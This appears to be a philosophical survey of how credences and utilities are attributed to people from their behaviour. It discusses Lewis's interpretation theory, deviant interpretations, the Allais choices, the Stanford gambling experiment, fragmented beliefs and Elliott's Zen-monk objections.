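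Someone can accept that contents are labels without being a functionalist. Davidson accepted it, according to *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement* (Davies 1999). This view also makes it easier to attribute beliefs to animals and small children. If having a belief meant having its content present to the mind, as *Folk psychological realism without representational commitments* describes the usual view, we might doubt that a mouse could have one. But if the content is a label, the mouse only needs a state that works in the right way, and we use the words "there is a cat by the left-hand hole" to label that state.

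The comparison with temperature has a limit, however. Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures, so we can use either. A credence of 0.7 with a wetting cost of 5 and a credence of 0.5 with a wetting cost of 7 both fit what Karl does with his umbrellas under clouds, but they describe different states of mind. Elliott compares the extra principles that choose between such descriptions to the fixed points of a temperature scale. But we chose the freezing point of water for convenience, whereas something has to make it correct to say that Karl is fairly confident of rain rather than undecided. More of Karl's choices would settle this case if we could rely on the assumptions behind them. But Lewis argues that even if we knew what Karl would do given every possible course of evidence, some completely bizarre beliefs and desires would still fit.

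## What rules out strange beliefs and desires that fit the same behaviour?

Suppose someone interprets Karl as wanting to get wet. On this interpretation, being soaked is worth +5 to him and being dry is worth 0. He also believes that an umbrella will drench him if it rains, and that he will stay dry without one. As before, his credence in rain is 0.7 under clouds and 0.1 under a clear sky, and carrying an umbrella lowers his utility by 1.

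| | Ordinary Karl carries it | Ordinary Karl leaves it | Deviant Karl carries it | Deviant Karl leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | −1 | −3.5 | 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5 | 0 |
| Clear sky | −1 | −0.5 | 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0 |

On both interpretations he should take the umbrella when it is cloudy and leave it when it is clear, because the strange desire offsets the strange belief. Heavier umbrellas don't help us choose between the interpretations, because on both he should stop carrying one under clouds when the burden of carrying it reaches 3.5.

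Evidence seems to help rule out the strange interpretation on which Karl takes his umbrella because he wants to get wet and believes it will make him wet. When he walks home under it and feels dry, he ought to learn that umbrellas keep people dry. If he wanted to get wet, he would then leave it at home next time, but he takes it again. We can save the strange interpretation only by giving Karl odder expectations. Perhaps he thinks the next time will be different, however often an umbrella has kept him dry. The rules of probability allow this, because conditionalisation constrains how Karl revises his credences but not which ones he starts with. We would also have to explain why he runs for a doorway when it rains, perhaps by supposing that he expects doorways to be wetter than the street.

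### Swapping worlds

Lewis gives a general argument that such patches are always available. He calls two possible worlds equivalent if the agent has exactly the same evidence and behaves in exactly the same way in both. Equivalent worlds can still differ in anything that Karl never observes. For example, one might be ordinary throughout and another horrible wherever Karl isn't looking.

Evidence never separates equivalent worlds, so when Karl learns something he either rules out a whole class of them or keeps the whole class. His acts don't separate them either, since he does the same things in all of them. To calculate the expected utility of any act after any evidence, we therefore need only two numbers for each class: its total credence and its average utility, weighted by credence. We can rearrange things inside the class as we like. Here is a class with two worlds in it:

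| | Credence and utility before | Credence and utility after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary where Karl isn't looking | 0.099 and 0 | 0.001 and −100 |
| Horrible where Karl isn't looking | 0.001 and −100 | 0.099 and 0 |
| Whole class | 0.1 and −1 | 0.1 and −1 |

If we do this in every class, Karl is almost certain that everything out of his sight is horrible, and he would hate it to be otherwise, but he still carries his umbrella on exactly the same days. Lewis doubts that a more realistic model would block the argument.

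### The bubble

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops the argument with the example of Karl, who sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes that he lives in a normal world. But perhaps he believes that things are normal only within a few hundred miles of him, wants to be rich in a world like that, and wouldn't care about money in a normal one.

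In an extreme version, nothing exists outside this bubble. Every ordinary world has a twin that copies Karl's surroundings and is empty beyond them, and we can move all of his credence to the twins. Or we can give him credences and utilities for whole classes and leave them undefined for anything finer. Karl then has no opinion about whether there is a world beyond his surroundings, and this interpretation fits his behaviour as well as the others do.

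The size of the bubble depends on what we think people observe and do directly. For someone in a windowless room, it might end at the walls. For someone on a mountain who is looking at the stars and throwing stones into the valley, it might be vast. If we directly observe only our own sensations, and directly do nothing but try to move, the bubble shrinks to the agent's mind. Most of us can't accept that result, though Williams notes that an idealist like George Berkeley, who denied that anything exists outside minds, could.

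The argument has a gap, though. It uses Jeffrey's rule, which evaluates an act by how good the news of it would be. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which considers what an act would lead to on each hypothesis about the causal background, and weights the results by the agent's credence in each hypothesis. In Williams's example, someone is deciding whether to announce progressive taxation. (I have changed the credences slightly so that they add up to 1.)

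An agent has credence 0.98 that the world is ordinary, in which case announcing is worth 10 and silence 0, and credence 0.02 that there is hellfire everywhere outside the bubble, in which case both are worth −100. Announcing has an expected utility of 7.8, and silence −2. Each hypothesis includes one world with an announcement, which has half of that hypothesis's credence. Lewis's recipe swaps the credences and utilities of these two worlds. Credence in hellfire rises to 0.5, and the expected utilities fall to −45 for announcing and −50 for silence. Announcing is still better, but by 5 instead of 9.8, so the swap would reverse the choice if announcing were worth 7 less under both hypotheses. Lewis's recipe therefore fails on his own theory of choice. Williams repairs it by swapping whole hypotheses instead of single worlds. Hellfire then gets credence 0.98 and the ordinary world's utilities,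 so announcing has an expected utility of 7.8 again.

### Mud, emeralds and kangaroos

Since fit isn't enough, Lewis also restricts the beliefs and desires themselves. Elliott distinguishes three kinds of restriction. The first concerns basic desires. Tastes differ, but we couldn't make sense of someone who wanted a saucer of mud for its own sake. The second concerns what people find plausible before they have any evidence. The third concerns contents and excludes gerrymandered ones, such as those involving the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". On one version of the definition, a thing is grue if it is green and someone has examined it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every examined emerald is then both green and grue, but someone who believes that all emeralds are grue expects the unexamined ones to be blue.

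These restrictions are presumptions, which other facts about a person can override. Lewis illustrates this with Saul Kripke's example of "quadding", which gives the same answers as adding unless one of the numbers is above some limit, in which case it gives 5. A student who has never worked with numbers above the limit may have done nothing to show which she intends. Lewis holds that, by default, she intends to add. To intend to quadd, she would have to do something that fits badly with adding, such as resolving to take up quadding to tease philosophers.

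The main problem with the deviant Karl is his beliefs rather than his desire, since plenty of children like getting soaked. It is unreasonable to expect umbrellas to start getting people wet after years of keeping them dry. It is also unreasonable to expect the world to stop a few hundred miles away, or to have no opinion about whether it does after watching roads disappear over hills. The presumption against gerrymandered contents helps less here, because empty space is not especially gerrymandered.

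Lewis explains that presumption by saying that some properties are more natural than others. Natural properties make for real similarity between things and appear in the laws of nature, and discovering them is ultimately a task for physics. He thinks we could not solve the problem of interpretation at all if every property were equally eligible to be part of what people think.

In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) replies that Lewis could drop naturalness without much damage. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. We could interpret her as wanting mud and believing that her order will get her some, but mud is hardly less natural than soup. We could also interpret her as wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Wanting this is even stranger than wanting mud, so a presumption against strange desires already excludes it. Schwarz also doubts that common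 sense makes physicists the final authority on what Mary wants. In *Lewis on magnetism*, a later reply to critics, Schwarz accepts that Lewis did give naturalness a role in fixing mental content, but observes that Lewis said very little about how it constrains credences and utilities.

Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness matters only because it affects what it is rational to believe. It takes more evidence to justify believing that all emeralds are grue than that they are green. But the properties we can safely generalise about needn't be the ones that matter to physics. We generalise easily about colours, which play little part in the laws of nature. Being an electron matters a great deal to physics, but we can generalise about electrons only once we know that it does. Everyone needs to distinguish the properties we can safely generalise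 about from the rest, he says, because otherwise the emeralds we have seen would support every prediction about the next one equally, and we could never learn from experience. If this is right, the presumption against grue is just part of the requirement that expectations be reasonable.

### Whose standards?

All of this relies on a standard of what is reasonable. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), ask whose standard it is, since different interpreters would assign Karl different credences. A bold interpreter might think that Karl's evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in rain, and a cautious one might think it supports 0.5. With suitable utilities, either credence fits what he does with his umbrellas when it is cloudy. But Karl's credence surely doesn't depend on which of them interprets him.

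In 1974 Lewis told us to go by our own opinions when attributing beliefs and desires to someone else. Schwarz objects that an explanation of belief shouldn't mention the contents of our own beliefs. He suggests replacing Lewis's general rule with particular ones, such as that people don't have a basic desire for mud or expect soup to turn into a kangaroo. Elliott similarly treats the restrictions as part of the common-sense theory that gives "belief" and "desire" their meanings. On this view the two interpreters are trying to apply a shared standard, and either may be mistaken. This avoids making Karl's beliefs depend on an interpreter, but nobody has written the list of rules, and it would probably not settle whether clouds should make Karl 70% or 65% confident of rain.

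### Strict or lenient?

Buchanan and Dogramaci argue in *Representation and Rationality* that neither strict nor lenient standards of rationality can fix what Karl believes. They are arguing against the view that the correct interpretation of Karl makes him as rational as possible, given his evidence and dispositions to act.

Suppose the standards are lenient, so that the same evidence permits more than one response. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. A bold Karl is confident the next one will be green, while a cautious Karl thinks it might well be blue. Both would love an emerald of either colour, so both go looking for the next one. Buchanan and Dogramaci think all their other dispositions could match too, and then neither evidence nor action would explain why their beliefs differ. They add that we could explain any difference in action by a difference in desire, because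 rational people can have almost any desires about gemstones.

Degrees of belief make it harder to match all the dispositions. Suppose the bold Karl has credence 0.9 in green and 0.1 in blue, and the cautious one has 0.6 and 0.4. They will accept different bets if we offer them chocolate for guessing the colour at various odds. We can make the cautious Karl bet like the bold one by rescaling his utilities so that he enjoys chocolate six times as much when the emerald is green as when it is blue. But that desire needs an explanation, unlike a desire for green emeralds. So presumptions about desire help Lewis more than the emerald example suggests, though Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt that even a basic desire for mud is irrational.

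Now suppose the standards are strict, and only one set of beliefs is rational given Karl's evidence. We can assign him those beliefs, look at what he does, and then assign whatever desires make his actions sensible. If he goes out under dark clouds without his umbrella, we conclude that he doesn't mind getting wet. Karl will then always count as perfectly or almost perfectly rational, which is absurd. Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that to avoid this, Lewis would need a long list of desires that are irrational whatever else one thinks, and they suspect that there are no such desires.

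Elliott replies that Lewis never held the view his critics attack. On the common-sense view, people have what Lewis called "a modicum of rationality", and an interpretation can go wrong by making someone too rational. Lewis's condition of fit also requires a person's basic desires to stay the same whatever their evidence. So if Karl leaves his umbrella at home one cloudy day but takes it on almost all the others, we can't say that he doesn't mind getting wet. We could say that he minds except on mornings when he is late and the umbrella is behind the door, but Lewis's presumptions count against such gerrymandered desires.

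This is a good answer if the standards are strict, but it helps less if they require only near-enough rationality, since they then presumably permit even more combinations of belief and desire. Here Lewis can appeal to inner states. If the bold Karl and the cautious Karl are in different brain states, and those states typically lead people to bet differently, the two can differ in belief even if they act alike. If their inner states are also alike, it is no longer clear that one of them is bolder.

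### How much can be left open?

Lewis and Williams both accept that there is sometimes no fact about which interpretation is correct, but Williams thinks the bubble would leave far too much open, because there would be no fact about whether anyone has ever thought about distant stars. An account of belief can leave it open whether Karl's credence in rain is 0.69 or 0.71, because we had no firm opinion about that to begin with. But we are much surer that people think about stars than of any theory of interpretation.

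In Lewis's model, an interpretation assigns credences and utilities to all possible worlds. The ordinary Karl and the Karl who believes in the bubble both have a credence that the world is empty beyond the hills, but it is close to 0 for the first and close to 1 for the second. An interpretation with bizarre contents therefore gets strengths badly wrong, so the bubble raises a problem about the strengths of beliefs as well as their contents.

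Swapping equivalent worlds changes some strengths more than others. Karl's credence that he will feel rain on his face tomorrow stays the same, because equivalent worlds agree about what he feels. His credence that it is raining in a town he will never visit or hear from can change enormously. A bet on the weather there wouldn't reveal that credence, because it could pay out only after someone reported the result, so it would measure his confidence in what will be reported. To infer his confidence in the rain itself, we have to assume that he has reasonable views about how reports are related to the weather.

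## How irrational can an agent be and still have credences and utilities?

To work out what Karl believes, we have assumed that he learns sensibly from his evidence and chooses acts with the greatest expected utility, but real people often do neither. If having beliefs and desires consists in being disposed to act in ways that make sense given them, someone whose choices don't fit together seems to have no definite beliefs or desires. We might find some strange credences and utilities that fit her choices, but then we credit her with a consistency she lacks. Neither result is easy to accept, since inconsistent people obviously have beliefs and desires.

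### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people make inconsistently. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random, and the prize depends on the number:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
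| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

You choose between A and B and then, for a separate draw, between C and D. Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain, while B has a 1% chance of leaving them with nothing. But they also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

Let U(0), U(1) and U(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If someone who prefers A is maximising expected utility, then

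U(1) > 0.01 · U(0) + 0.10 · U(5) + 0.89 · U(1), so 0.11 · U(1) > 0.01 · U(0) + 0.10 · U(5).

If she also prefers D, then

0.90 · U(0) + 0.10 · U(5) > 0.89 · U(0) + 0.11 · U(1), so 0.01 · U(0) + 0.10 · U(5) > 0.11 · U(1).

These contradict each other, so no utilities fit both preferences. Supposing that she misjudges the chances doesn't help. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize under A as under B, and the same prize under C as under D, so they make no difference to either comparison. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B to D.

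We can make her choices fit expected utility theory by describing the outcomes more finely. Suppose the three utilities are 0, 10 and 12, but getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worth −20 because of the regret. Then A is worth 10 and B 9.9, while C is worth 1.1 and D 1.2, so she maximises expected utility by choosing A over B and D over C. This may be true of some people, but it's dangerous to use the method freely. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of people who will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but won't make the same drive to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they get a special pleasure from large percentage discounts, but if we put every bias and impulse into someone's utilities, it becomes trivial that she maximises expected utility.

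Some inconsistencies are hard to explain away like this. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between a bet that they would probably win and a bet with a bigger prize, and later had them bid for each bet separately. People who chose the likelier bet often bid more for the other one. Suppose someone chooses the likelier bet but values it at $3 and the other bet at $4. Then she prefers the likelier bet to the other bet, values the other bet as much as $4, prefers $4 to $3, and values $3 as much as the likelier bet. These preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of utilities can represent them.

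### Gambling with wages

Even so, Ramsey's method has had some success with real people. Before Davidson wrote about radical interpretation, he helped run an experiment at Stanford that used Ramsey's method. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes described it in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955) and presented it to a wider audience in their book *Decision Making* (1957).

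The experimenters gave 19 male students $2 each to gamble with during a two-hour session. To use Ramsey's method, they needed an event that each student considered as likely as not. Coins didn't work, because in pilot studies most people preferred to bet on one side. So they had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. To within a cent, all 19 students were indifferent about which syllable they bet on.

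The experimenters gave losing 4¢ a utility of −1 and winning 6¢ a utility of +1, and looked for amounts with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. For example, one student was roughly indifferent between losing 4¢ for certain and an even chance of winning 6¢ or losing about 10¢ or 11¢. The larger loss must have had a utility of −3 for him, since the average of 1 and −3 is −1. If every cent had mattered equally to him, that loss would have been 14¢.

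The experimenters could then use these numbers to predict further choices. For example, a student should be indifferent between an even-chance gamble on amounts with utilities of 5 and −3 and one on amounts with utilities of 3 and −1, since both have an expected utility of 1. Fifteen of the 19 students passed all the checks, within the few cents that the method allowed. Twelve of these 15 did not value money in proportion to its amount, so they weren't just choosing the larger average payout. The experimenters retested eight students after a few days or weeks, and seven gave much the same answers.

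They also measured the credence of seven students that a four-sided die would land on a particular face, using three different sets of prizes. For five students the three measurements were compatible, and four of them had a credence below the true chance of ¼. For one of the other two students, one set of prizes implied a credence of at least 0.41 and another implied at most 0.35.

These conditions made it easy to be consistent. The gambles were for small change and had only two outcomes each, and the experimenters delayed most of the payouts because winning and losing had affected later choices in the pilot studies. It's quite possible that the same students would be inconsistent when choosing between Allais's gambles, where the prizes are in the millions.

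In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974), Davidson compared consistency in people's attitudes to the conditions for measuring length. If one stick could be longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we wouldn't know what it meant to give them lengths. Similarly, he thought that someone has beliefs and desires only if her attitudes are consistent enough. On this view, some consistency is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, so experimenters couldn't discover that people who have them lack it altogether.

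But the four students who failed the checks surely had beliefs and desires. Two of them disliked gambling with their pay and clearly wanted to do the stapling instead. The other two were tense, asked for advice and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically. If Davidson is right, having beliefs and desires must require consistency across most of what a person does, with room for exceptions such as a session of gambling.

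### Can a theorem define the attitudes of real people?

Meacham and Weisberg argue that classical representation theorems are useless for defining the credences and utilities of real people, because the Allais choices and preference reversals show that people don't meet the theorems' conditions.

The claim that people approximately meet the conditions is trivially true if "approximately" is loose enough. Meacham and Weisberg think the claim is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction describes people better. But several theories do, including the cumulative prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which an outcome's weight in a decision need not equal its probability.

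We might instead say that someone's credences are those the theorem would assign her if her preferences did meet the conditions. But she could become consistent in many ways, and we have no evidence about which of them would make the theorem's numbers correct. Even if we did, we would learn only what credences she would have if she were consistent, not the ones she has now.

We also can't just stipulate that "credence" and "utility" mean whatever numbers the theorem gives. Most people would then have neither. And advising anyone to maximise expected utility would be pointless, because anyone who had credences and utilities would already be doing it.

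These are good arguments against defining credence and utility by a classical theorem. They don't refute Lewis, who bases his definition on common sense instead, because it has never been common sense that people are perfectly consistent.

### Near-enough rationality

Lewis requires Karl to be only approximately rational, so the best interpretation may attribute to him the mistakes that people usually make, and it isn't the most flattering one.

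This gives us more ways to interpret someone who prefers A to B and D to C:

| Utilities of nothing, $1 million, $5 million | A | B | C | D | Her mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 12 | 10 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | choosing A |
| 0, 10, 10.5 | 10 | 9.95 | 1.1 | 1.05 | choosing D |
| 0, 10, 12, with regret at −20 | 10 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | none |

On the first two interpretations she makes one small mistake, and on the third she makes none. We can't tell from her two choices which interpretation is right, but we might be able to tell from other facts about her. Savage at first preferred the options corresponding to A and D in a version of the problem. After setting out the tickets in a table like the one above, he changed his mind about the second choice and said he had corrected an error. The second interpretation fits him best. The third is a better fit for someone who still wants both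 A and D after looking at the table, and who dreads having thrown away a million. Lewis's account can use these differences because it includes what people would do given further evidence and reflection.

Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about the students who failed. When a student fails a check, we learn that his choices as a whole don't fit together. It doesn't follow that the last choice was the faulty one, and his earlier choices are not better evidence of what he really wants.

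### The gambler's two opinions

People's credences, like their choices, can be inconsistent. The philosopher Patrick Maher describes a gambler whose bets on coin tosses conflict with her bet that the tosses are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose she will bet on either side of the first toss at even odds, but after heads she bets as though tails had a probability of 0.6. Her bets then imply a credence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in two heads in a row. But she also bets as though she were 95% sure that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, the chance of two heads is 0.25, so her credence in two heads should be at least 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24.

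In *Betting on Theories* (1993), Maher holds that a person's credences and utilities are the ones given by the interpretation that makes the best sense of her preferences, provided it makes good enough sense of them. So the gambler can have credences even if one of her bets doesn't fit them. Eriksson and Hájek object that interpretivists can't assign incoherent credences to anyone. To make sense of the gambler, it seems we should always assign her coherent credences and explain away any bets that don't fit. But it is natural to say that her opinions really do conflict.

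In this case, however, an incoherent interpretation makes more sense of her. Credences can obey the laws of probability without matching the chances, so we could take all her bets at face value and suppose that she is 95% sure that the first toss has no influence on the second, but expects tails after heads anyway. This is coherent, but it is much stranger than supposing that she has two opinions and hasn't noticed that they conflict. If Charity requires us to attribute reasonable beliefs as well as consistent ones, it can favour an incoherent interpretation.

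But Lewis's condition of fit rules out such an interpretation, because P is a probability function and any credences it gives the gambler are therefore coherent. Lewis needs another way to describe her.

### Beliefs in fragments

Lewis's solution was to divide a person's beliefs into internally consistent fragments that guide the person in different situations. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalls thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could rely on each belief on different occasions without trouble because he hadn't put them together.

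The gambler may act on one fragment at the table, where she takes heads to make tails more likely, and on another in a conversation about statistics, where she doesn't. We can describe each fragment with its own probability function. How confident she is of two heads in a row then depends on the setting.

Fragments are only useful if we don't use too many of them. We could fit the Allais choices by supposing that one fragment chooses A and another chooses D, but people often make these choices a minute apart in the same situation. If we allow a new fragment for every choice, we can fit any pattern of behaviour. A fragment explains something only if it guides many choices in a kind of situation that we can identify without looking at those choices.

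### A theorem for people who make mistakes

Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* allows incoherence within a single set of credences. Its theorem extends the earlier one that does not assume ethical neutrality, and both cover only gambles with two outcomes. Elliott thinks ordinary people come close to maximising expected utility in these simple cases even if they fail in complicated ones.

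Each credence depends only on how someone values gambles on that one proposition, so her credences in related propositions can be inconsistent. In one example, her valuations of gambles give her a credence of 0.75 in P but only 0.25 in "P or Q", although "P or Q" is true whenever P is. She can even have some confidence in a contradiction. Under the theorem, she can also overlook logical connections, since on Elliott's preferred reading she has to treat two propositions alike only if she believes that each implies the other.

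The theorem still assumes a good deal. The agent's credences in a proposition and its negation always add up to 1, her preferences between the simple gambles must be transitive, and she must believe enough propositions to degree ½. We also need to know some of her attitudes first, including which propositions she has credences in and which she thinks imply others. Elliott admits that the theorem doesn't provide this information, so it too takes some contents for granted.

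Elliott thinks the least plausible condition is that all of an agent's gambles on a proposition must imply the same credence. The student whose credence came out at 0.41 or more with one set of prizes and 0.35 or less with another violated it. Without this condition, the theorem gives the smallest range that includes every value the agent's gambles imply. If she values one gamble on a proposition at halfway between its prizes and another at a quarter of the way, the range is from ¼ to ½. For the student, it would have to include everything from 0.35 to 0.41. Elliott treats such a range as a limit on what the agent's credence could be. She might have a precise credence within it and value gambles inconsistently, or her credence might be imprecise.

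As Elliott points out, the Allais choices don't violate the theorem's conditions, because option B has three possible outcomes. But similar problems arise when options have no more than two. Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979 that most people prefer 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning 4,000 pounds has utility 1, the first preference implies that winning 3,000 pounds has a utility above 0.8, and the second implies that its utility is below 0.8.

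We can still fit these preferences if we let credences differ from the stated chances. Suppose 3,000 pounds has a utility of 0.75 for her, and her credence in winning the 80% gamble is only 0.7. Both preferences then maximise expected utility. But this seems to misdescribe someone who believes the stated odds and simply likes certainty. Elliott assumes either that the person has no special attitude to risk or that we are considering what she would prefer if she had none. For many people we would have to work out the latter, which requires knowing how much of their caution comes from their attitude to risk and how much from doubt about the odds.

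### How near is near enough?

Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, observes that the standard theory only distinguishes coherent credences from incoherent ones, and asks how we might measure the degree of incoherence. A simple measure is the loss that a Dutch book guarantees. In Schwarz's example, someone with a credence of 0.5 where coherence required 0.6 lost 10p on £1 bets. With a credence of 0.59, she would have lost only 1p. But we can only measure her incoherence this way after we have assigned her credences, so the measure doesn't tell us how inconsistent her behaviour can be before she has no credences at all.

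If we allow for error when we assign credences to an agent, more credences fit the agent's behaviour. Karl's limit of 3.5 for carrying an umbrella under clouds implied a credence of 0.7 in rain, if getting wet has a disutility of 5 for him. If he might misjudge the limit by 10% either way, his credence could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.77. If he might misjudge it by 100%, his credence could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and we can learn nothing about what he believes from his behaviour with the umbrella.

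There is probably no general answer to how much error we should allow, but we can keep the allowance from making the account empty. The Stanford experimenters fixed the size of the error in advance, used some choices to assign utilities, and used others to test those assignments. Four students failed the test, so it wasn't trivial. Another option is to let people choose differently on different occasions. In an earlier experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee counted someone as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it about half the time. Davidson and colleagues thought this more realistic than their own assumption that nobody changes their mind during a session, but they found it hard to say what would then confirm that they had measured utility. Davidson later worked on theories of this kind with the economist Jacob Marschak in *Experimental Tests of Stochastic Decision Theory* (1957).

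This makes "near enough" precise for a particular set of choices and a particular rule. Meacham and Weisberg could still ask why we should measure nearness to expected utility when other rules predict people's choices better. Elliott replies that most of these rules closely resemble expected utility, since they combine something like credences with utilities and recommend the option with the highest weighted average. The choice of rule may not matter if we only want to know whether someone thinks she will probably win, but it does if we want to know whether her credence is 0.7 or 0.8. In Kahneman and Tversky's example we have good reason to say 0.8, because that is what she was told, but people rarely learn the chance that it will rain or that a mushroom is poisonous from such a reliable source.

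## Can beliefs and sensible behaviour come apart?

People whose choices are inconsistent still act sensibly most of the time. But philosophers have also imagined people who never act on their beliefs, and machines that always respond sensibly although they don't seem to believe anything. If such cases are possible, having beliefs and desires involves more than behaving in certain ways.

### Spartans and paralytics

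In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), Hilary Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to suppress every sign of pain. They don't wince, scream or clench their fists, and if they mention being in agony, they use a pleasant voice. After millions of years, their descendants won't even talk about pain, and pretend not to know the word. But they still think to themselves that a pain is unbearable, and that screaming would disgrace the family. If the story is consistent, a whole community can be in pain without any of the usual behaviour.

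The story is a weaker objection to an account of belief and desire than to an account of pain. The spartans want to avoid disgrace more than they want to scream, so their silence makes sense and satisfies Lewis's condition of fit.

Suppose, similarly, that a woman expects rain but never lets this affect anything she does, even when she is alone. It's less clear that she expects rain than that the spartans are in pain, because we can't just imagine how expecting rain feels. We would have to look at what goes on inside her. Putnam thinks we could have good evidence of this kind. Suppose scientists found a way to decode brain waves into sentences, and the sentences matched what ordinary people said they were thinking. If the same method produced coherent complaints about pain from the spartans' brains, which are otherwise just like ours, the simplest explanation would be that they were in pain.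 The method could also show that the woman expects rain.

Total paralysis is a more direct problem for Rationalisation. If Karl can't move at all, lying still is his only option, so it has the greatest expected utility whatever credences and utilities we give him. Yet he may still believe that it's raining and hope that someone has shut the window.

Lewis can interpret Karl's inner state by what that kind of state does in most people. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes another solution, which replaces dispositions with capacities. We describe someone's dispositions by listing what he would do in response to each stimulus, and his capacities by listing what he would do if certain internal conditions also held, such as having working muscles. Karl has the capacity to shut the window but not the disposition. Block admits that a behaviourist may think this concedes too much,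 since it mentions what is inside Karl.

### The Zen monk

Paralysed Karl has preferences that he can't act on. Eriksson and Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences at all. He looks across a valley and is confident that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. The puritan who refused to gamble could still consider which arrangement she would rather have, but we would learn nothing about the monk's confidence by asking him this.

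If every outcome has the same utility u for him, the expected utility of any act A is

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · u + … + Cr(Sₙ) · u = u · (Cr(S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ)) = u,

because his credences add up to 1. Changing his credences makes no difference to this. Ramsey's formula for measuring credence doesn't help either, because it divides one difference in utility by another, and for the monk this gives 0/0.

Elliott imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who are both completely indifferent but have different credences. For example, Zee's credence that the mountain is Everest might be 0.9 and Zed's 0.6. Neither monk has any preferences, so their present preferences can't be what makes their credences differ.

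Elliott thinks complete indifference is conceivable, though one might object that even a monk would rather see an end to suffering than be kicked in the shins. Elliott also thinks the argument doesn't need complete indifference. The mushroom finder has strong preferences, and we saw that with only three outcomes she ranks all nine possible acts the same way whether her credence in a paddy straw is 0.6 or 0.9. Elliott calls people like her, whose preferences fit more than one set of credences, "non-denominational monks".

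Eriksson and Hájek conclude that if the monk is possible, no account that ties the concept of credence to preference can be right. Elliott replies that the monk would be a counterexample only to the claim that a person's present preferences always determine her credences, which he doubts many people have ever believed. Ramsey's theorem, for example, applies only to someone who considers a neutral proposition as likely as not, and we can test for that only if she prefers some outcomes to others. So the theorem gives no answer about the monk, rather than a wrong one, which makes Ramsey's account incomplete. Maher, who treats credences as part of the best interpretation of someone's preferences, could say either that there is no fact about which credences the monk has, or that something besides his preferences determines them.

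The other things Lewis appeals to don't distinguish Zee from Zed. His condition of fit covers what they would do after any course of evidence, and both monks would remain indifferent whatever they learned. Charity depends on what their evidence supports, but we can suppose that they have had the same evidence and upbringing. If that evidence supports only one credence, at least one monk is irrational. Elliott accepts this, but an account of credence should cover irrational monks too.

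### Changing the desires

Elliott's own solution is to ask what the monks would prefer if they kept their credences but had different desires. Suppose each valued noodles at 1, tea at 0.75 and going without at 0, and had to choose between tea and a gamble that gives him noodles if the mountain is Everest and nothing otherwise. Zee would take the gamble, which is worth 0.9 to him, but Zed would take the tea, because the gamble is worth only 0.6 to him.

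An onlooker who saw only this choice might think that Zed shared Zee's credence and was just very fond of tea. So Elliott considers the whole range of preferences that a state of belief could produce. He illustrates this with Robo, a see-through robot built to follow something like expected utility theory. Robo's head has two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des", and each can be in many states. His behaviour depends on both, and different combinations often produce the same behaviour, so we can't infer his beliefs from what he does. But we can find out how he would behave if "bel" stayed in one state while "des" went through all its states.

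For any credence function P, the theory of choice tells us which preferences to expect:

R(P) = the set of all preference rankings that P would produce when combined with some utility function.

The monk's total indifference belongs to R(P) for every P, so we can't infer anything about his credences from it. But if different credence functions always have different ranges, at most one of them can match what a given state of "bel" would do. We then interpret the states of "des" in the same way, and check that we haven't mistaken the beliefs for the desires.

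Elliott doesn't prove that the ranges always differ, because he leaves the exact theory of choice open, but he gives a reason to expect it. If two credence functions disagree about a proposition, we can choose utilities that make some sure outcome exactly as good as a bet on that proposition according to the first function but not the second. This requires many options, because with finitely many acts there are only finitely many possible rankings, and so only finitely many ranges, too few to give every credence between 0 and 1 its own. Representation theorems also need many options, but Elliott's account doesn't require the agent to already have preferences among them.

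Elliott's account is looser for people because they aren't built to a specification. To have credences P is to be in a state, perhaps of the brain, that comes close enough to playing the role P plays in a typical, well-functioning human. The most important part of that role is its links to actual and possible preferences. On this view, Zee's and Zed's credences differ because something in their heads differs, and that difference would lead to different choices in people with ordinary desires. The account ties credence closely to preference but still implies that Zen monks are possible.

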